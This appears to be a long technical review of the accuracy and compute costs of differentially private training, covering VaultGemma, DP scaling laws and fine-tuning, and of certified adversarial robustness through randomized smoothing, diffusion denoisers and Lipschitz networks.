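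*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) argues for using public data. To diagnose patients from written descriptions of their symptoms, a model has to learn grammar, which isn't private, as well as facts about particular patients. Training privately from scratch treats both as sensitive, so it loses accuracy by protecting information that doesn't need protection. Some people have also opted out of privacy protection, so their data can be used without it.

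The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the general structure of a chat message isn't sensitive and that a curated source such as Wikipedia may carry little risk. *Advancing Differential Privacy* warns against treating everything on the internet as public and repeats the concern about benchmarks. It is still unclear whether truly public data would be enough to keep the loss of accuracy this small.

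#### Evidence from medical images

Medical images are a better test because they are sensitive and look unlike most pictures on the web. Mokhtari and colleagues used EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs graded for damage from diabetes. They report AUC, on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%. Their best private model without public data scored 67.4% at ε = 8. Pretraining on ImageNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, raised the score to 80.8%.

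How much accuracy is lost to privacy here depends on the baseline. The same pretrained network scored 83.6% without privacy, only 2.8 points more than the private version, but that comparison measures the effect of adding privacy to one setup. The best non-private result that Mokhtari and colleagues cite for EyePACS is 95.1%, so a hospital that chose the private model over that one would give up 14.3 points.

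Private training lowers scores more on chest X-rays, even when the private and ordinary models use the same network. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares the two kinds of training on five X-ray collections. With random starting parameters and ε ≤ 9, the private models scored between 50.4 and 56.5. ImageNet pretraining raised their scores to between 61.3 and 78.9, but the same pretrained networks scored 9 to 15 points higher when trained without privacy.

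Larger pretraining sets may help more. Tramèr and colleagues cite a later study that pretrained on JFT and a larger version of ImageNet, and came close to the best non-private results on medical images, including chest X-rays. They add that the study did not train a model from scratch for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed. On present evidence, public pretraining also reduces the accuracy lost to private training on medical images, but the loss of under two points on ImageNet is too low to use as a general estimate.

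### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma is a language model with a privacy guarantee that covers all of its training data. Its design is close to that of Google's other Gemma models, and Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and science articles as Gemma 2. The developers shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens, which freed compute for larger batches. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 per sequence is much stronger than the ε of 8 in most of the image results.

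*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| ARC-E (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
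| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, with no options to choose from) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The loss of accuracy varies greatly between tests. VaultGemma keeps 80% of Gemma 3's above-chance performance on SIQA, 58% on ARC-E, 39% on HellaSwag and 28% on TriviaQA. TriviaQA depends most on remembering particular facts, many of which appear in few documents, so an algorithm that limits the influence of every sequence would likely do worst there.

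Some of the gap probably comes from improvements Google made between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 rather than from privacy, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and training recipe.

Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years ago. This lag is an average across tests with different results. VaultGemma scores almost nine points below GPT-2 on HellaSwag, so its lag there is longer, but it scores five points above GPT-2 on TriviaQA.

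The five-year figure also leaves out how much compute VaultGemma needed. It trained for 100,000 steps with an average of 517,989 sequences per step, which comes to

517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 53 trillion tokens

or about four passes through the data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, not counting the extra work of clipping. GPT-3 needed almost exactly the same amount, with about 175 times as many parameters and a 177th as many tokens. VaultGemma therefore used as much compute as GPT-3 to perform roughly like GPT-2.

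That comparison doesn't show how many times more compute private training needs. A developer training without privacy would not normally use all of GPT-3's compute on a one-billion-parameter model, and private training favours a different balance between model size and batch size.

In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorization when researchers tested it on about a million samples of its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they counted outputs that differed by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some text, though the newer ones had memorized less.

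### More false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that when private models have failed to learn a fact, they often make something up rather than leave it out or say that they don't know. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles on given topics, used another language model to split their articles into individual claims, and checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

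VaultGemma scored 39.5% on science topics and 43.2% on AI topics, while Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4% and 51.9%. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, scored 50.3% and 49.4%, so the gap doesn't come only from Gemma 3's newer data. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, about the same as VaultGemma, even though the articles were all written after GPT-2 was trained and were probably in VaultGemma's data.

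Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science topics too recent to be in GPT-J's original training data. The scores on those topics were as follows.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
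| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The losses of three to six points at ε = 8 are small relative to the scores, but about as large as the four or five points that fine-tuning without privacy had added. On AI topics, adding privacy at ε = 8 eliminated the whole gain. Private fine-tuning did little or no harm to what GPT-J had already learned, since scores on articles from its original training data barely changed.

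The scoring model is imperfect, so Ramesh and colleagues also had five computer science students check claims from a sample of the AI articles. The students did not always agree with the automatic scores, but they too found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

The likely cause is that privacy noise flattens the model's predictions. The privately fine-tuned models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, so wrong names and dates are more likely to appear.

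Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, to see how often a model must encounter a fact to learn it. Without private training, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With private training at ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass. The invented facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, and private training does badly on small datasets, so these thresholds may not apply to a large corpus.

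Perplexity, the measure researchers most often use for language models, can miss this damage entirely. It measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. In the science experiment, the model fine-tuned with ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the non-private one, while making more false claims. An estimate based on perplexity alone would have shown no loss on those topics, or even a gain.

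### Unequal losses between groups

Average accuracy can also hide large losses for some groups of people. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy much more for classes and groups with few training examples. For instance, a gender classifier was less accurate for black faces than for white faces, and private training widened the gap. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis. Clipping and noise affect rare or complex examples more because fewer other examples in the batch have similar gradients.

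Later work confirms that the losses are unequal. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by 7 points for well-represented classes and 68 points for an under-represented one. On two datasets of personal records, however, the smaller group did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the loss also depends on the type of model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data.

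How unequally private training affects different groups seems to depend on the method. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy and fairness, cites a comparison of DP-SGD with PATE, in which many models train on separate parts of the data and a final model learns from their noisy votes. PATE also affected groups unequally, but less so than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. Researchers have proposed several changes to private training that narrow the gaps in experiments, though the survey notes that these don't guarantee fairness.

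Groups that lose more accuracy can also get weaker privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each training example, which can be lower than the limit that applies to all of them. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. In gender classification from photographs of faces, the average ε was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

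## How the cost of privacy changes with model size, data and compute

In 2022, De and colleagues showed that large, well-tuned image classifiers can perform well under private training, including a standard 40-layer network that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Many researchers had feared a "curse of dimensionality", because the norm of the noise added in private training grows with the size of the model.

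Size still matters in theory, though. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* proves a bound on the gradient that remains after private training (a remaining gradient of zero would mean that no small change could improve the model). In its usual form, the privacy term of the bound is proportional to

√(√d / (N × ε))

where d is the number of parameters and N the number of examples. To keep this term constant for a model 100 times larger, a developer needs ten times as many examples or a tenfold larger ε. But this is a worst-case bound, and real training may do much better. To find out how much size matters in practice, someone had to train private models of many sizes.

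### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. A model with a loss of 5.89 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.3%, while a model with a loss of 1.66 typically gives it about 19%.

Private training adds ε to the list of variables, and the number of people in the dataset also affects how much noise is necessary. Training a model for every combination would have been far too expensive. McKenna and colleagues avoided this by assuming that privacy affects learning mainly through the noise-batch ratio, the amount of noise on the averaged gradient. They could then train models at different noise levels and work out afterwards which privacy guarantees each level would allow. The procedure was as follows:

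1. They trained versions of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Every batch had 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, and the runs lasted up to 128,000 steps.
2. They used 18 noise-batch ratios, from about one ten-millionth to 1/64, and also trained without noise. With noise, they tried three learning rates.
3. They recorded the loss every 100 steps and smoothed the results so that loss always fell with more steps and rose with more noise. To predict the loss of longer runs, they fitted the curve L = E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps and E is the level that the loss approaches.
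4. They interpolated between the measurements, which gave an estimated loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio in the range.
5. For a given compute budget, they listed the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that would use it up. A privacy accountant gave the noise-batch ratio that each combination would need for a chosen ε and number of people. They then looked up the estimated loss and picked the lowest.

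The last step needs no training, so McKenna and colleagues can use the same experiments to study almost any privacy budget. This also means they never ran most of the configurations they recommend. The recommended batches often contain hundreds of thousands of sequences, while every batch in the main experiments had 1,024.

To check whether this matters, they trained the smallest model with different batch sizes at the same noise-batch ratio. In one test the loss was 3.59 with batches of 128, 4.01 with 2,048 and 4.06 with 8,192. They had expected larger batches to do at least as well and could not explain the worse results. Since the loss rose only slightly between 2,048 and 8,192, the predictions for very large batches are probably only slightly too optimistic.

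### Smaller models and more text

With 10²² FLOPs and text from 100 million people, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ under ordinary scaling laws for the same compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the private model would train on about 17 trillion tokens, or 170,000 per parameter. The ordinary model would train on about 170 billion tokens, or 17 per parameter, which is close to the standard rule of 20.

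For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, and higher still for very large compute budgets. Private training needs large batches to average out the noise, and making the model smaller is usually the best way to free compute for them. A smaller model also uses less compute at inference, which offsets part of the extra compute used in private training, although its answers are worse.

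If each of the 100 million people contributed one sequence, training on 17 trillion tokens would take more than 300 passes through the data. None of the experiments completed a full pass, so the fitted losses don't account for any harm from repeating data. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results best describe a case where each person can supply unlimited new text.

Choosing a good configuration makes a large difference. They compared their recommendations with three fixed configurations that each used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, with data from ten million people:

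| Model | Parameters | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 1,295 | 7,500 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 15,879 | 5,000 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 283,061 | 2,500 |

BertLarge is close to what someone following an ordinary scaling law would choose, and it performed very badly for most privacy budgets. A privacy expert who knew the value of large batches might choose BertTiny. The recommended configuration matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute, and matched BertLarge with less than a hundredth of the compute.

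These factors of 5 and 100 result from a poor configuration, which a developer can avoid. Anyone who estimated the cost of privacy by adding noise to a standard training run could therefore overestimate the compute needed by a factor of 100. The configuration doesn't have to be exactly optimal, since many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps come within 1% of the lowest loss.

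### Where extra compute stops helping

In ordinary training, more compute has kept lowering the loss even at very large scales, but in private training with a fixed ε and a fixed number of people, the loss almost stops improving beyond some amount of compute. For 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues put this amount at roughly 10²⁰ FLOPs, with a model of 114 million parameters, while their more detailed list of saturation points gives 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The two figures may use different cutoffs, since the curve flattens gradually. The higher figure is a sixtieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

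The table shows six of the saturation points from the detailed list.

| People | ε | Compute at saturation (FLOPs) | Best model size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 5.89 |
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 2.26 |
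| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |

At ε = 1, each tenfold increase in the number of people raises the amount of useful compute about 140-fold. More people can also offset the higher loss from a stronger privacy guarantee. Ten million people at ε = 4 give a loss of 2.81, almost the same as one million people at ε = 64 (2.82), so in this case having ten times as many people makes up for a roughly 16-fold reduction in ε.

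Because of saturation, a compute multiplier can have no finite value. A developer with text from ten million people cannot reach a loss of 3 at ε = 1 with any realistic amount of compute, but could reach it by raising ε to 4 or collecting text from more people.

### Why compute, data and ε have to grow together

A simple formula by Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, explains most of this pattern. TAN stands for "total amount of noise", which they define as 1/η, where

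η = (B/N) × √(T/2) / σ

Here B is the batch size, N the number of examples, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. Roughly, η compares one example's total contribution to training with the total noise. They found that when σ is above about 2, ε depends almost entirely on η:

ε ≈ η² + 2η√log(1/δ)

Fixing ε and δ therefore fixes η. Rearranging the definition then gives the noise-batch ratio:

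σ/B = √(T/2) / (N × η)

The batch size does not appear on the right-hand side. Once σ is above 2, a larger batch requires proportionally more noise, so the noise on the averaged gradient stays the same. Only data from more people, a larger ε or fewer training steps can reduce that noise.

When σ is below 2, the approximation fails and ε rises steeply as σ falls. Sander and colleagues call this the "privacy wall". A developer in this range can double both the batch size and σ, which leaves the noise-batch ratio unchanged but makes ε much smaller. The developer can then reduce the noise without exceeding the original ε. Extra compute is therefore useful until σ reaches about 2. If the developer collects more data or accepts a larger ε, σ reaches that level at a larger batch size, so more compute becomes useful again.

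The language model results fit this account well. For 100 million people and ε = 1, the best configuration at saturation uses 58,000 steps with batches of 220,000, for which the formula gives σ ≈ 3.3. The other five rows of the table give values between 2.5 and 4.7. Sander and colleagues recommend a σ between 2 and 4, based on image classifiers.

McKenna and colleagues found that with a modest ε, increasing the model size eventually stops helping, even with unlimited compute.

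#### Very weak guarantees

The privacy wall probably also explains their most surprising result. At ε = 1,000, the best ratio of tokens to parameters kept rising with compute, as it does at ε = 1, whereas in ordinary training it stays roughly constant. This is surprising because such a large ε gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data (though it may still prevent an attacker from reconstructing the record). With so weak a guarantee, one might expect the model to train almost like an ordinary one.

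Because ε rises so steeply once σ is small, making ε a thousand times larger reduces the noise by a much smaller factor. With ten million people, weakening the guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 64 lowers the loss at saturation from 3.73 to 1.66. But enough noise remains that a developer can give up nearly all of the formal protection and still have to use its compute to train a small model on a great deal of text.

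### Cheaper tuning for image classifiers

Sander and colleagues also used their formula to reduce the compute needed for tuning. One private training run on ImageNet, with batches of 16,384, took four days on 32 GPUs, so trying many settings was impractical. They divided both the batch size and σ by 128 and kept the number of steps the same. This left the noise on the averaged gradient unchanged, so the small run predicted the large run's results well with 1/128 of the compute. The small run provides almost no privacy, because its σ is only 0.02, so they used it only to choose the settings and then did one full-size run with ε = 8.

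They reached 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, and later work has barely improved on that. Repeating De and colleagues' method gave 30.2%. Better settings, such as a different learning rate and milder changes to the training images, raised this to 36.1%. Doubling the batch size and using a quarter as many steps added the last three points and halved the compute. In total, accuracy rose by nine points without weakening the privacy guarantee.

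The simulation isn't perfect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same at every batch size, but on ImageNet it fell steadily as batches grew, even with a constant noise-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues later found the same effect in language models. Sander and colleagues suggest that the natural randomness of small batches helps training.

They measured the effect of data separately by training on different amounts of CIFAR-10 with the same batch size, noise and number of steps. The model reached 71.1% accuracy at ε = 13.7 with 25,000 images, and 74.0% at ε = 7.1 with all 50,000. Doubling the data nearly halved ε and improved accuracy without using more compute.

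### A billion parameters

McKenna and colleagues project that a developer could optimally train a one-billion-parameter model with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ FLOPs. For training without privacy, an earlier scaling law suggests using the same compute on about 20 billion parameters and two billion examples.

The projection goes beyond the evidence, because their largest model had 778 million parameters. It is also hard to reconcile with their list of saturation points. For a billion people, ε = 16 and 10²³ FLOPs, the list gives a best size of 330 million parameters. The eight largest models in the list are all exactly this size, so the limit may come from the range of the experiments rather than from privacy. A billion parameters could still be close to optimal, because many configurations have nearly the same loss.

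Another reason for caution is that all the main experiments used one family of models (BERT), one dataset of about 3.3 billion words and one optimizer, a private version of Adam. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas chatbots predict the next token from what comes before. The optimizer is probably the least serious of these limits. In tests on a 30-million-parameter GPT model, *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* found that private Adam did best near the optimal batch size.

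The dataset could matter more. Shanmugam and colleagues compared the norms of the gradient and the noise on two image datasets of the same size, using the same network, batch size and ε. With batches of 4,096, the gradient's norm was 1.75 times the noise's on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 times on the harder CIFAR-100. A harder task may therefore need much larger batches than a scaling law fitted to an easier one would suggest.

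#### The prediction for VaultGemma

Google's researchers revised the method before training VaultGemma. They ran each configuration with seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the results to estimate the best rate. McKenna and colleagues had treated the loss partway through a long run as the final loss of a shorter run, which tends to make short runs look worse than they are. For VaultGemma, the researchers trained five separate models for different numbers of steps and used only the final losses. From these they predicted losses on a dense grid and interpolated as before.

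*VaultGemma* reports that the finished model's loss was within 1% of the prediction. The model was trained on about 53,000 tokens per parameter, well inside the range that McKenna and colleagues had recommended. This is good evidence that the method works at a billion parameters, although it comes from a single model. It is weaker evidence that the method predicts compute accurately, because where the loss curve is nearly flat, a 1% error in loss can mean a large error in the estimated compute needed to reach a given loss.

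VaultGemma's results cannot confirm the earlier projection because its budgets were different. It was trained on roughly 13 billion sequences, with an ε of 2 instead of 10, and used about three times the projected compute.

### Tuning on a small model

Developers of non-private models often save compute by tuning the learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one. Maximal update parametrization (µP) makes this possible by adjusting each layer's learning rate according to its width. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that µP fails in private training when the noise added for privacy is much stronger than the gradient.

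Clipping keeps a layer's gradient about the same size at any width, but the strongest component of the noise grows with the square root of the width. µP scales the whole noisy update to a suitable size, so a smaller part of the update comes from the data in wider layers. Changing the learning rate cannot correct this, because it scales the gradient and the noise equally.

Their solution is to give the small model the same ratio of noise to gradient in each layer as the large model will have. If the large model's hidden layers are four times as wide, the small model needs twice as much noise there. They also adjust the clipping of individual layers, since the input and output layers do not widen with the rest. In tests on simple networks, image classifiers and GPT-2, the best learning rate then carried over from narrow models to wide ones.

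The old concern about dimension was therefore partly right. Wider layers have a worse signal-to-noise ratio, but large models can still outperform small ones.

### More people or more text from each

In most real datasets, each person contributes many examples, and user-level privacy hides all of that person's examples. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* explains that this takes much more noise than hiding a single example, and that the problem gets worse as models grow.

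*Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for several simpler learning problems, the privacy cost falls in proportion to 1/n for n people, but only 1/√m for m examples from each person. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the cost 100-fold if it comes from new people, but only tenfold if it comes from the same ones. A company with a few very active users thus faces a higher privacy cost than the size of its dataset suggests.

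*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) evaluates two ways to provide user-level privacy. One trains with ordinary example-level privacy, then uses the group privacy rule to extend the guarantee to all of a user's examples. The other changes DP-SGD to limit the influence of each user instead of each example. In the experiments, the modified DP-SGD sampled the same number of examples from every user, and the paper suggests that varying this number could improve the results.

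### Larger models in private fine-tuning

The advice to use smaller models does not seem to hold for fine-tuning. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 with ε = 6.8 to turn structured data into sentences. It scored the output by BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches sentences written by people.

| Model | BLEU |
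|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, private | 38.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium, private | 42.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, private | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, private | 43.8 |
| Non-private baseline | 48.1 |

As the model grows, the gap to the baseline shrinks from 9.6 points to 4.3, although each increase in size helps less than the one before. There is only one baseline, so part of the improvement may come from larger models doing better at this task with or without privacy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the larger of two RoBERTa models (a later version of BERT) scored 87.8% with privacy, and the smaller one scored 83.5%. The larger model scored 90.2% without privacy, so privacy reduced its accuracy by 2.4 points.

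Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better suited to private fine-tuning. This probably differs from pretraining because a pretrained model has little left to learn, and because someone else has already supplied the compute to pretrain it, so the developer doesn't face the same tradeoff between more parameters and larger batches. McKenna and colleagues did not establish how their scaling laws would change for fine-tuning, so their saturation points should not be used to make predictions about it.

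## How robustness is certified and what a certificate costs to compute

Certified robustness concerns changes to a model's inputs rather than to its training data. Most of the research is on image classifiers, because an attacker can usually make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation.

A proof of robustness to small perturbations needs an exact definition of "small". A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers (three colours at 32 × 32 pixels), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation changes these numbers. Its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The norm ball of radius r is the set of all images within a distance r of the original. It is round for ℓ2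 and a box for ℓ∞.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Radii in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are not interchangeable, because the same change can have a very different size in each norm. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by two levels out of 255 is a perturbation of 0.008 in ℓ∞ but 0.43 in ℓ2.

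### Attacks and proofs

Adversarial training is the most successful defence that comes without a proof of robustness. For each training image, an attack algorithm searches the norm ball for a perturbation that causes a large error, and the model then learns from the perturbed image. Researchers test the trained model by attacking it again. The search can miss the worst perturbation in both training and testing, and many defences looked strong until someone designed a better attack.

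A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with such a proof. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, set out how it relates to the other measures:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a model has 60% certified accuracy and 75% accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy is somewhere between the two. The gap may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both. If the proof is loose, using certified accuracy to estimate how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust will therefore overstate the loss.

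*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be robust even when there is no practical way to prove it. A model can also be easy to certify but not robust, like a linear classifier whose decision boundary runs close to the data. A certificate can be valid even when the prediction is wrong, as when a classifier confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

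Checking robustness exactly is impractical for large networks. The problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero), so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In 2019, exact methods could handle networks with at most about 100,000 internal values. Practical methods are conservative, meaning that they may fail to certify a robust prediction but do not certify a fragile one. Randomized smoothing, Lipschitz networks and interval bound propagation all work this way, though smoothing allows a small probability of error that the user sets.

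### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that decides by vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, so they have little effect on the vote.

The first guarantee for smoothing used inequalities from research on differential privacy, since noise can hide a small change to an image much as it hides one example in DP-SGD. That guarantee was loose. Cohen and colleagues proved the best one possible for Gaussian noise when nothing is known about the classifier except its votes:

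R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. No ℓ2 perturbation shorter than R can change the winner. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases R to 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that would produce the same vote. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share p at the original image, the most fragile one has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the winning share to

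Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to half. Any other classifier keeps at least as large a share. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so smoothing can certify networks of any size or design.

Nobody can compute a neural network's exact vote share, so a certificate requires sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as the likely winner.
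2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound p on its true vote share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Using 100,000 copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues computed one certificate in 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer time on a small device: 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 certificate on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, even with a network designed to be small.

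#### Diminishing returns from sampling

The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. After n unanimous votes, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on the vote share is 0.001^(1/n), which gives the following limits for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on vote share | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
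| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 takes ten times the compute and increases the maximum radius by 19%. The next tenfold increase adds only 14%. A larger σ raises the maximum radius in proportion, but the classifier then has to classify noisier images.

When the vote is less one-sided, extra copies add little to the certified radius. If 90% of the votes go to the winner, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.55 and 100,000 copies certify about 0.63. A developer who needs only a small radius can therefore use far fewer than the customary 100,000 copies.

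Predicting a label without its radius takes much less compute. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet prediction. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can therefore force the system to abstain by pushing the vote towards a tie, without causing a wrong answer.

### Smoothing with pretrained models

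The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, but one trained only on clean images usually does badly on noisy ones, leaving no clear majority to certify. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Denoised smoothing avoids that training by removing most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The same proof applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a classifier.

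Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it gradually, so their developers have already trained them to clean up images at many noise levels. The method needs only a conversion between two ways of describing noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image, whereas a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α plus noise with variance 1 − α. The two match when

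σ² = (1 − α) / α

For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own scale, α is 0.8. The procedure finds the stage of the diffusion process with that α. It then multiplies each noisy copy of the image by √0.8, runs the denoiser on it once and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Finally, it counts the votes as before.

Generating an image takes hundreds or thousands of denoising steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in a single step, which is also faster. They suggest that the first step already uses all the available information about the original image, and that later steps only add invented detail.

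Combining an existing 552-million-parameter diffusion model with an existing 305-million-parameter classifier required no new training, and it gave the best certified accuracy then reported on ImageNet for perturbations of moderate size. The added development cost of robustness was therefore close to zero, although other people had paid to train the two models. Certification still took a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, the combined system processed 825 images a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so a certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies of an image took 121 seconds. One GPU would need two weeks to certify the 10,000 test images at a single noise level.

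Other ways of using diffusion models are slower still. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, found that an earlier method, which uses many denoising steps and several votes per copy, took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. A diffusion model can also act as the classifier by choosing the label that best helps it reconstruct the image, but it then has to try every label. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, reduced this work 1,000-fold on ImageNet by reusing the same noise for every label and ruling out unlikely labels early.

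### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A classifier's output is a list of scores, one per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The gap between the two highest scores is the margin. If we know an upper bound on L, the margin gives a certificate directly:

R = margin / (√2 × L)

The √2 arises because a perturbation can lower the top score and raise the second one at the same time. With L = 1 and top two scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the margin is 0.7 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.49. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, and the result is certain rather than 99.9% certain. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase the radius, because L would also be ten times larger.

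The hard part is finding a useful bound on L. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually bound it by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. The product is always a valid bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With 20 such layers, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a millionth of what the true constant would give.

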